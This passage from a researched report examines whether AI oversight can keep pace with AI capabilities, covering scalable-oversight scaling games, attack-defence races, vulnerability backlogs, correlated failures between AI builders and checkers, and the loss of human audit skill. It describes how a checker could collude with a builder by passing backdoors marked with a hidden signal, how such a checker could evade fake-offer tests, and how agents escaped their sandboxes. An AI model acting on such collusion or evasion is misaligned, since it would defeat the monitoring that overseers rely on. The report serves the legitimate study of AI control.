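Carlsmith's immediate goal is only an "alignment MVP", an AI as good at alignment research as the best human experts, so people would not yet have to judge superhuman work. He is cautiously optimistic that reaching this goal will take many experiments but few major ideas that people can test only by argument. He concedes that somebody would still have to combine varied evidence into one safety assessment, the step that goes wrong in the ten-paper example. If people needed a lot of AI help with that assessment, it would have to come from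 systems that were not yet as good as the best experts.

### Two unfinished remedies

Bowkis and colleagues do not rule out automated alignment research. They think developers must train agents to do well at tasks that people are bad at grading, and they discuss two ways to do this.

One approach is to train an agent on a similar task that people can grade, and rely on the skill carrying over. For example, developers who want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since those predictions are easy to check. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent will learn to predict bad tests. Developers also cannot measure how well the skill has carried over, because they would have to grade the task they cannot grade. They would need to understand generalisation well enough to predict it. Carlsmith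 suggests training an AI on problems at one level of difficulty, testing it on a second level that people can still grade, and using the result to estimate its performance on a third that they cannot. That works only if nothing important changes between the second level and the third, and Sparrow's racist poems show that good behaviour on one task may not extend to another.

The other remedy is scalable oversight, which includes methods such as debate and iterated amplification. When these methods split up a safety assessment, some of the pieces will still require judgement. For instance, human experts might disagree about how much they can learn about Agent N+1 from an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model. Splitting the problem helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

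Combining the pieces of evidence into an overall judgment is also an unsolved problem. Debate suits an argument whose conclusion follows if every step is correct. But in a safety assessment, each piece of evidence supports only a probability, and these probabilities depend on one another. Ten reviewers could each correctly approve one of the ten papers without noticing that all ten rely on the same theory.

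Bowkis and colleagues propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check properly. They would also ask an AI to hide errors in a collection of papers and see which review methods expose them. They suggest testing oversight methods on questions that an expert can grade but a layperson cannot, and on finished research that the AI has not seen. All these tests need somebody who knows the right answer, but Bowkis and colleagues expect alignment research to become harder to judge as agents design more elaborate experiments and gain more ways to misbehave. Once agents surpass the best human experts, developers may have to rely on oversight methods that they could test only on easier questions.

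## Can defences be hardened as fast as capabilities grow?

A developer who judges today's system correctly may still lose control of a later one if defences improve too slowly. The control margin depends on how fast attackers, whether AI systems or people using them, become more capable and how fast defenders harden potential targets.

### A toy race

Suppose, with invented numbers, that attack capability doubles every four months and the strength of defences doubles every eight. In two years, attack capability grows 64-fold and defences grow eightfold, so attackers gain on defenders by a factor of eight. If the defences could at first withstand attacks ten times as strong as anyone could mount, that lead would disappear after about 27 months. Doubling the initial lead would delay this by only eight months.

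This model is crude, partly because attack and defence have no common unit. A system that can complete tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as good at breaking into a bank. The model also assumes that a stronger attacker can eventually defeat any defence, which is not always true. If a proof shows that a program can never read another program's memory, and the proof's assumptions hold, even a more intelligent attacker cannot make it do so, and this defence does not need to improve as attackers do. Whether defences keep up then depends on how much of the world people can protect with such guarantees, and how soon.

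Closing most of the ways into a system may not be enough. Suppose there are 100 ways into a data centre, and an attacker has an independent 1% chance of succeeding with each. The chance that at least one works is 63%. If engineers close 90 of them for good, the chance falls to about 10%. But if attackers then become eight times as likely to succeed with each of the other ten, it rises back to 57%. Closing the last ten would bring it to zero, however capable the attacker became. But those ten are likely to include deceiving the staff, and nobody can prove that an employee will never be deceived.

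### What favours each side

Defenders can read all their own code, including parts that outsiders never see, and search it for flaws before release. They can also get the best AI models first. In April 2026, Anthropic began giving selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding security flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners were using it by May. Carlsmith adds that competition from well-behaved AI systems throughout the economy will make it harder for a rogue one to gain money and influence, though he doubts that safety efforts should focus on this.

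Attackers need only one way in, and they benefit when defenders are slow to install patches. In Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*, a US health research official says health care organisations take 491 days on average to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors. At the rate in the toy model, attack capability would grow about sixteenfold in 491 days. Some old equipment will never get a patch because its maker has closed or stopped supporting it.

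A repair can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that the analyst firm Gartner has warned that the time between a patch and an attack based on it has collapsed. Attackers can use AI too. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Google has confirmed the first real attack to exploit a previously unknown flaw with a method developed by AI. A superintelligence might also devise several kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, and defenders cannot prepare specifically for those.

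AI may also create flaws faster than people remove them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine AI models, which found that at least 62% of the programs were vulnerable. It also cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to think their code was secure. Newer models may write more secure code, but the total number of flaws could still rise if companies use AI to write far more software.

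### A competition in automatic repair

The AI Cyber Challenge tested whether AI systems could find and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA, a research agency of the US defence department, ran it from 2023 to 2025. In the final, systems built by seven teams had about 143 hours to examine versions of real software in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws.

Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The announcement also describes 68% as the share of discovered flaws that the systems patched, but that share is 80% (43 of 54). In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% and patched 25%. In the final, they took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers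 had not planted, and supplied 11 patches for them.

These totals combine the best work of all seven systems. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK* that much of the difference between the teams came from whether their systems kept running. The winner scored almost 80% more than the runner-up, whose system stalled partway through, possibly because it ran out of disk space. More than 75% of most teams' patches were correct, but two teams got only 32% and 23% right, mainly because their systems submitted bursts of bad patches on a few tasks.

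The organisers could measure this because they had planted the flaws themselves and tested each patch against every team's attacks. Maintainers of real software have no complete list of flaws and attacks to test against, and they must also persuade users to install the patch.

### How many reported flaws people fix

Project Glasswing shows what happens outside a competition. Besides helping its partners, Anthropic used its models to search open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. The company and outside security firms check many of the findings before reporting them to the maintainers. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

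| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share of flaws patched doubled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported an average of 21 flaws a day, while the number known to be patched rose by about three a day.

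In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 reported to them by then, so the average presumably reflects the ones they fixed quickly. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

Organisations that repair their own code can move much faster. In three weeks, companies used another Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. These organisations had paid staff, so they did not have to wait for a volunteer to read a report.

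The backlog in open-source software could be smaller than the table suggests. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and they normally have 90 days before the details become public. Some reports are also wrong. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

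The security company VulnCheck gives a much bleaker count, with 217 of 37,966 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. But dividing 217 by 37,966 exaggerates the failure, because Anthropic had published details of only 7,349 findings, and the larger total appears to include what Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) calls candidates, which are suspected flaws that nobody has checked. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic had not released enough detail for outsiders to make sense of its data.

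The backlog has not yet led to many known attacks. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic's work and knew of real attacks using only two of them. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is weak evidence about what more capable attackers could do with the rest.

AI has made finding flaws much faster, but software is no more secure until somebody fixes the flaws and users install the fixes. AI could speed up the fixes too, as the competition showed. Maintainers would then need a way to trust thousands of patches they had no time to read.

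Even if one model finds no flaws, the next one might. Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview as it had with Claude Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. According to HotHardware, Mozilla has argued that AI could eventually eliminate previously unknown flaws. That would require developers to keep removing old flaws faster than new code adds more, even as each new model exposes flaws that earlier ones missed.

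### How fast attackers and AI researchers are improving

The four-month doubling time in the toy model is close to one published estimate of AI progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks these systems can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that this length was doubling about every 4.2 months. The institute also found that two recent models had exceeded the trend in autonomous hacking ability. Two results are too few to tell whether the trend has steepened or the models made a single jump. Either way, anyone who had planned their defences around the earlier trend would have been underprepared.

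AI systems are also doing more of the research that produces their successors. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company made these ratings using its own models. It also found no sustained doubling in the pace of its research, so AI's share of the work can grow much faster than the overall pace. One possible reason is that researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish, just as large numbers of discovered flaws stay unfixed until maintainers can get to them.

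Greater capability can weaken a defence even if nobody attacks it. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes while working on a problem. In September 2026, OpenAI said the reasoning of its model Astra had become harder to monitor. If this continues, developers will have to replace one of their most convenient checks to keep the protection they already had.

Agents under test also reached outside systems several times in 2026, including in three cases listed on Anthropic's *Security* page. But more capable models do not always behave worse. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the model, released in November, is better at finding flaws and less inclined to escape from its test environment. This evidence comes from the company's own controlled tests, and it concerns the model's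 tendency to escape, not how well the environment would hold against a model that was determined to.

### Whether safety has a feedback loop of its own

Carlsmith's plan depends on a safety feedback loop that can outpace or restrain the capabilities loop. Some critics think safety has no such feedback loop. When AI improves AI capabilities, it produces a better researcher that can immediately start on the next improvement, but a server that AI has repaired can't do research. Safety gets better workers only when capabilities advance, and the same advance makes the problem harder. Companies also have stronger commercial reasons to invest in capabilities. On this view, each advance leaves safety further behind, and only a halt would let it catch up.

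The best reply is that safety research can use the AI workers that the capabilities loop produces. Suppose a company's AI systems do as much work as three million top researchers, and it assigns a fifth of that labour to safety. In two months, safety would receive 100,000 researcher-years of work, as much as 10,000 top researchers could do in a decade. If making the next system safe takes less work than that, it doesn't matter that capabilities research received four times as much labour. Safety research can also support restraint, for example by producing evidence that convinces a company to wait.

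The reply works only if the AIs doing the research can be trusted with work that people cannot fully check, which brings back the circularity objection. It also assumes that more labour produces proportionally more safety, though in Glasswing many more discoveries led to relatively few repairs. Carlsmith accepts that if safety work cannot use AI labour about as well as capabilities work can, a hard alignment problem will probably lead to disaster unless developers show great restraint.

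Some safety work makes later safety work easier. Engineers can reuse a library of proved results in the next program, and a better tool for detecting deception can help researchers build the next one. A patch for a single server has no such effect. So a company that wanted a real safety loop would put much of its AI labour into reusable tools and results, even if it could report a more impressive number of fixes by writing patches.

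### Climbing in small steps

Most bootstrapping plans have each AI oversee a slightly more capable one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimates how often this would succeed. It models oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a usually stronger Houdini, which tries to escape it.

Each player has an Elo rating, the measure of skill used in chess. If G is the Guard's rating in a game and H is Houdini's, the Guard's chance of winning is

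1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal, and about a 9% chance when its rating is 400 points lower. Engels and colleagues assume that skill at a game depends on general ability. A player is hopeless below some level of ability, and above it skill rises linearly with ability until a second level, where further ability makes no difference. In tic-tac-toe, for example, two perfect players always draw. A defender with a proved property is in the same position as a perfect tic-tac-toe player, since a cleverer opponent can't do any better against it.

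They then had language models play four games against one another. To represent general ability they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. From the results, they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the final Houdini were 400 points above the first Guard in general ability:

| Game | What the Guard must do | Success rate |
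|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a malicious function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The Debate result is less impressive than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Success becomes less likely as the gap widens, though in Debate it levels off near 50%.

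These rates already assume the best number of steps. At each step, a Guard oversees a slightly stronger Houdini, which then becomes the next Guard. Smaller steps are easier to win, but the Guard has to win at every step. The table below applies the formula to an invented case in which the total gap is 800 points and both players improve at the same rate. Each column assumes a different chance that a Guard would beat a Houdini of equal general ability.

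| Number of steps | Guard wins 99% at equal ability | Guard wins 91% | Guard wins 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 83% | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 88% | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 87% | 27% | 0.03% |

If the game strongly favours the Guard, several steps are much better than one, but too many give it extra chances to fail. If the game is even, the Guard is more likely to lose than win at every step, so more steps make overall success less likely. Small steps therefore cannot fix a method of oversight that gives the overseer no advantage. Developers would first have to find tasks or rules that favour the overseer, for instance by requiring a proof that a simple program can check.

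Engels and colleagues also consider what happens if developers have to repeat the whole climb. If each climb has a 10% chance of ending in permanent loss of control, the chance that people are still in control falls to about 50% after six or seven climbs. This is the minimal model with a constant h(t).

Their results give some reason to think h(t) could fall instead. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, Guards gained more from greater general ability than Houdinis did. If that pattern continued, a step of the same size would get easier as both players became more capable. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gained more, so the same step would get harder. This was mostly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

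The experiments are a weak basis for predictions about superintelligence. The games were simple, and the models played Houdini because the researchers told them to. Real overseers might also make the same mistake at several steps, which is not accounted for in the multiplication. The calculation is also valid only if a beaten Houdini becomes a trustworthy Guard, but a system that loses one contest might have learned to wait for a better opportunity.

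## Do AI checkers fail independently of AI builders?

A chain of AI overseers is weaker than it looks if they all miss the same things. People cannot read everything that AI systems write, so other AI systems will have to do much of the checking. Developers may use the same model to build and to check, or two models trained on much the same data. The checker may then miss the same flaws as the builder, and the second check adds safety only to the extent that the two systems make different mistakes.

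### The escape rate

Ghanem, a computer scientist at Keele University, measures this with a formula based on older research into reliable software. For each case x that a builder handles, b(x) is the chance that it makes a certain kind of error, and t(x) is the chance that the checker misses that error if it is there. If nothing else about the case links the two, the chance that an error gets past both is b(x) × t(x). Averaged over all cases, the escape rate is

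E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

E[b] is the builder's average error rate and E[t] is the checker's average miss rate. Their product is the expected escape rate if the cases that are hard for the builder are no harder than others for the checker. The covariance, Cov(b, t), corrects for any correlation between the two rates. It is positive if the checker tends to do worse on cases where the builder does worse, and negative if it tends to do better on them.

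Suppose an AI writes 1,000 programs, 40 of which handle time zones. It gets half of those 40 wrong and the rest right, for an error rate of 2%. To test the checker, engineers take correct versions of all 1,000 programs and plant an error in each. The checker misses 24 of the 40 errors in the time-zone programs and 26 of the other 960, or 5% overall. If the builder and checker failed independently, one program in 1,000 (2% × 5%) would contain an error that escapes. But all 20 of the builder's own errors involve time zones, where the checker misses 60%, so 12 escape, and the covariance between the builder's and checker's failures accounts for the additional 11.

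The coincident-failure ratio is Ghanem's term for the actual escape rate divided by the predicted one. Here it is 12, which is also the checker's miss rate on the builder's own errors (60%) divided by its miss rate on errors from elsewhere (5%). A ratio of 1 means the builder and checker fail independently. Because the ratio describes a pair, the same checker may be independent of one builder and nearly useless with another.

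Ghanem recommends measuring the ratio separately for each type of flaw, and again whenever either model changes. One overall figure can mislead. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a paper on panels of AI judges, describes cases in which the judges' errors become less correlated on average while wrong majorities become more common. This happens when the judges fail together on one group of questions, as the builder and checker do on time zones.

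### Programs written separately

Long before AI could write software, engineers tested whether separately written programs fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without consulting one another, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two will rarely fail on the same input.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests before the main trial of a million. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected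 from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

The students made some of the same mistakes. Several checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if that angle is either 180 degrees or zero, but more than one student left out the zero case. Students at different universities also shared failures, so a common teacher does not explain them.

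Critics blamed the students' methods. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities had reached the same conclusion. Their reply also shows that majority voting still reduced failures. The average program failed about 700 times per million tests, while the average group of three failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed about once per million tests.

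Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the original specification to five coding agents, running a total of 23 models, and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry tests. Two or more of these 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, while 115 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. There were 158 pairs of programs from different coding agents in which both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of these pairs, both failed on exactly the same tests.

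Many of the programs made the same mistake. The specification required them to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains the points. These programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points are nearly in a line, that circle can be enormous even though a small one would contain them.

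Majority voting cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131 per million tests, but one very bad program, which failed 10,469 tests, accounts for 218 of the original 387. Voting removed isolated failures but not shared ones. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs, 11,844 never failed, and the rest failed an average of about 416 tests each, close to the maximum of 419 for any group.

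In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of tasks, with twelve models writing programs for 224 contest problems. Majority votes among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement they would have if the programs had failed independently. This fell to 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Asking the models for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. Choosing the models carefully helped more, and the best pair achieved 69%. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model.

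Programs that failed in different ways often did so for the same reason. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the grid's contents were arranged. Nogueira and colleagues consider contest problems a best case for independence because their specifications are short and unambiguous.

### From builders to checkers

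These experiments compare builders with other builders. A checker has a different job, so it might notice an error that it would have made as a builder. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has directly measured whether AI systems from a shared source fail together across building, defending and testing.

Some evidence suggests that checkers share builders' blind spots. In their reply, Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused shared failures. They suggest that people who write tests tend to overlook what programmers overlook. For example, someone who forgets that an angle can be zero will not test that case.

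AI judges often share mistakes too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge about 1,000 items and found that all nine were wrong on 51 of them, when independence predicts fewer than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. For a panel of k judges with average correlation r, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

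k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For this panel, the answer is 2.18. If more judges of the same kind joined, the figure would never rise above about 2.6.

Other results are more encouraging. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that repeated reviews by the same model overlapped by only 52.2% in their findings, so a second review can find something new. *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (2025) used four specialised checking agents whose results had correlations of only 0.05 to 0.25. Together they caught 76.1% of the bugs in a set of 99 code samples. However, low correlation among checkers does not show that they are independent of the builder, because all four might still miss the errors that the builder is most likely to make.

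### Whether better models make the same mistakes

For control to get easier over time, checking should improve as AI improves. Better AI builders and checkers each make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes they still make may become more alike.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models on multiple-choice tests. Two accurate models will often agree because both are usually right, so the study measured agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce by chance. Two wrong answers counted as agreement only to the extent that the models favoured the same wrong option. The study grouped the models into five accuracy bands and compared models from different developers within each band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

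Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges favour models that make mistakes like their own, even after accounting for accuracy. A judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% against 41%. Such a judge could approve a successor partly because it makes mistakes like the judge's own.

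*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found, in other sets of models, that more accurate models made more similar errors. But Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite when they compared different models on programming tasks. The weaker models shared simple errors that the stronger ones avoided, so the stronger models' failures were more distinctive. Programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together. The results may differ because there are more ways to be wrong in programming than on a multiple-choice test. None of these studies covers the most capable models of late 2026.

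If errors do become more alike, checking may still improve, though by less than developers think. Suppose that in the time-zone example, the next generation halves the builder's error rate to 1% and the checker's miss rate on planted errors to 2.5%, but the checker still misses 60% of the builder's own errors. If the two failed independently, escaped errors would fall by three quarters, from 1 to 0.25 per 1,000. The actual number only halves, from 12 to 6 per 1,000, and the coincident-failure ratio rises to 24.

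Very high reliability is also harder to measure. If two checkers each miss one dangerous flaw in 1,000 and fail independently, they will both miss the same flaw one time in a million. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, testers would need to try about three million realistic flaws without a joint miss. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for systems that must be extremely reliable. An AI developer probably can't show that two checkers will almost never fail together, though it can show that they often do.

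### What each kind of check catches

Suppose an AI writes the software for an insulin pump. The specification caps the hourly dose at an amount that is safe for adults but could kill a small child, and a hospital plans to use the pump on its children's ward.

A reviewer from a different model family might catch a slip peculiar to the builder, such as resetting the hourly total at midnight, but miss an incorrect dosing formula that both models learned from the same web pages. Using another company's model does not guarantee independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Ghanem points out that an existing engineering standard defines independent checking by whether the checkers' methods, management and funding are separate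 from the developer's. Two firms could meet that standard while using the same AI.

Ordinary testing tools are not trained on the AI builder's data, so they can catch certain faults whichever model wrote the code. A sanitiser checks a running program for forbidden uses of memory, and a fuzzer feeds it unusual inputs to try to make it crash. But if a drug pump's software runs smoothly while delivering the wrong dose, neither tool will detect the error.

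A proof can show that no sequence of button presses will exceed the hourly limit, which would rule out the midnight error. If its assumptions about the pump were correct, the proof would hold even if every AI reviewer had the same blind spot. It still would not protect the child, because the software would meet its specification.

None of these checks can establish that the specification is right, since each compares the software with a requirement that somebody has already chosen. A second AI might usefully warn that the limit is unsafe for children, but its advice could leave out the same considerations as the specification, particularly if a similar model drafted the specification. A nurse who knows where the hospital will use the pump has information that the specification lacks. The people the system serves can be wrong too, but Ghanem argues that they are the ones entitled to make the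 final decision about what it should do.

Human reviewers also have different weaknesses from AI reviewers. Ghanem cites evidence that small alterations which reliably fool AI classifiers affect people much less, and only under severe time pressure. But people who see the AI's verdict first may adopt its assumptions. He therefore recommends that they record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, which they can do only if they still have the skill to form one. He also proposes an experiment to test whether the order changes the coincident-failure ratio.

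### Mistakes and collusion

The coincident-failure ratio measures shared mistakes, so it is a poor measure of deliberate cooperation between two systems. Suppose a checker misses 5% of planted errors and 5% of the builder's accidental ones, giving a ratio of 1. If the builder inserts a backdoor that serves both systems' goals, the checker may still approve it every time. Its honest reports of planted errors would also make people more likely to trust that approval.

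Ghanem warns that an adversary who learns which flaws the testers plant can prepare for them, so he would keep the test cases secret and change them regularly. These precautions work less well against a builder and checker that can recognise each other's signals, like the hidden offer in Yudkowsky's story of staples and paperclips. The checker could report every flaw that lacks the builder's signal, including all the ones the testers planted, and let through the one the builder marked.

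Using different model families is also a less certain remedy for collusion than for mistakes. Two very different systems might cooperate if both expected to gain. Copies of one model might do so without communicating, because each could work out what the other would decide. Goel and colleagues mention that similarity might help AI agents cooperate usefully, but also scheme together. The intrusion into Hugging Face makes joint misbehaviour by AI agents more than a theoretical concern, but it does not show how often a checker would protect a builder.

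An attacker could also make the builder and checker fail together without any collusion between them. Corrupted examples planted in public training data could teach one model to write a certain flaw and the other to accept it. Error tests would reveal this only if they included that flaw. A fuzzer or proof checker has no training data to corrupt, so it could still catch the flaw if the flaw violated a property that the tool checks.

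Developers could test whether the checker would deliberately cooperate with the builder by sending it fake offers to cooperate that appear to come from the builder and seeing whether it reports them. A dishonest checker that suspected a test would report them all, so a good result would not prove that the checker was honest. But if fake offers were common and convincing enough, a dishonest checker could never be sure that a real one was safe to accept.

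## Will people keep the ability to audit what AI builds?

People can check an AI's work more independently than a second AI can, but only if they understand what the first AI has built. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains how automation can weaken that understanding.

She was writing about factories and aircraft that a computer ran while a human operator watched, ready to take over if something went wrong. Operators who stop running a plant by hand lose the skill, and they need more skill than usual in an emergency because the plant is already malfunctioning. The first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand, but later generations would not have that experience.

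People don't keep a skill by watching a machine use it. Even a motivated person stops noticing rare events after about half an hour. Making operators keep a log may not help, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". The company also expects the operator to judge whether the computer's decisions are good. Bainbridge calls this task impossible, because the company installed the computer on the grounds that it makes better decisions than the operator.

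AI development could go the same way. Suppose a company's AI systems write its software, the tests for that software, the monitor that watches it run, and a weekly report on what the monitor found. An engineer approves each of these. The company now has more tests, monitoring and approvals than it did before AI, so its control looks stronger. But if the engineer could not explain what she approved, the company is relying on the AI systems both to write the software and to check it.

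Public documents about AI agents already describe records of what agents do more often than independent checks on it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 research papers and other public documents. They found that 37 clearly described monitoring records, but only four clearly described a check independent of the agent. The agent that did the work may also explain and validate it. Companies may have independent checks that they do not disclose, so the count does not show how rare such checks are.

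People could lose the ability to audit AI's work for three reasons. AI systems may produce more than anyone has time to read, the work may be too hard to understand, or too few people may learn the skills to understand it. Hiring more reviewers would help with volume, but not if the work is beyond any human or the reviewers are untrained.

### More than people can read

Anthropic has said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its main codebase in May 2026. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield cite this figure, and similar ones from OpenAI and Google, in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). They also point out that when Anthropic says Claude "leads" research, a person has supervised the work and approved the result, but need not have understood it. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look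 at raw code anymore".

Outsiders cannot see how carefully staff at these companies read code, so Bodkin and colleagues studied public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. Over that time, the median regular contributor came to submit nearly three times as much code.

In June 2026, people still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, roughly the same share as in early 2024. But they wrote far fewer comments per line. The last two rows of this table follow from totals that Bodkin and colleagues give:

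| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI use detected | June 2026, AI use detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Share of the early-2024 rate | 100% | 46% | 36% |
| Lines in the average reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments on the average reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Reviewers wrote about a quarter fewer comments on each change, so most of the drop per line came from the changes getting longer. The drop still suggests that each line got less attention, but comments are an imperfect measure of understanding. A reviewer may write nothing because they understood the change and found no problems, and can object to a variable's name without understanding the code at all. The number of comments would also fall if the code improved, if an automated reviewer caught small mistakes first, or if AI produced long, repetitive files that needed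 little discussion. Bodkin and colleagues say that a change in such figures does not necessarily mean that people understand less, or a stable figure that they understand enough.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses internal company records to follow 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of changes each engineer merged, with help from AI. The company reached that goal in ten months. Each reviewer came to handle about twice as many changes. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. People also approved more changes without comment.

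Even so, the company did not have to undo or repair a larger share of its changes, and AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than others. Perhaps AI review was good enough for this company's software. But a company undoes a change when somebody notices a problem, so these figures are weak evidence about faults that stay hidden, such as a backdoor.

Review work has grown elsewhere too. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 developers said their projects had more changes to review since AI-written changes became common.

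### More than people can follow

Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI work to overwhelm human oversight long before the work goes beyond what experts can understand. But people may already find AI-written code harder to follow than their own, even when the code is ordinary. Developers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that with AI they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. They also spent less time reading documentation and stepping through programs to see how they worked. They reported almost no change in how much they found and fixed bugs, but the survey did not test whether their skill at this had changed.

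*ChatGPT: Friend or Foe When Comprehending and Changing Unfamiliar Code* (2026) describes a study of people changing a program they did not know. AI seemed to let people with a moderate grasp of the program finish a task that similar people without AI could not. But even with AI, participants struggled to form an accurate picture of how the program fitted together. So a person may be able to make a working change to a system they could not audit.

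These studies do not show what would happen if an AI produced designs too complicated for any expert to understand. Bainbridge thought that if people have to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and work at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. AI developers could set the same rule, but they would lose some of the speed and performance they wanted from AI.

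### Fewer people who learn how

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people learn less when AI helps them. In the study, 52 mostly junior programmers worked on two tasks using Trio, an unfamiliar Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. A random half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on understanding the ideas behind Trio, reading code and finding errors in it.

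Anthropic reports that people who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, while those who didn't averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill that auditors need most. Using AI did not make people significantly faster on average.

Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who delegated the coding to it scored below 40%, according to InfoQ (2026), while those who asked it about concepts scored 65% or more. The few who had it write the code and then worked to understand the result averaged 86%. Shen and Tamkin did not assign people to these approaches, so the best scorers might have learned more anyway. The experiment was also short and used GPT-4o, a much weaker model than those of late 2026. It measured how well people gain a new skill, not whether experts lose skills they already have.

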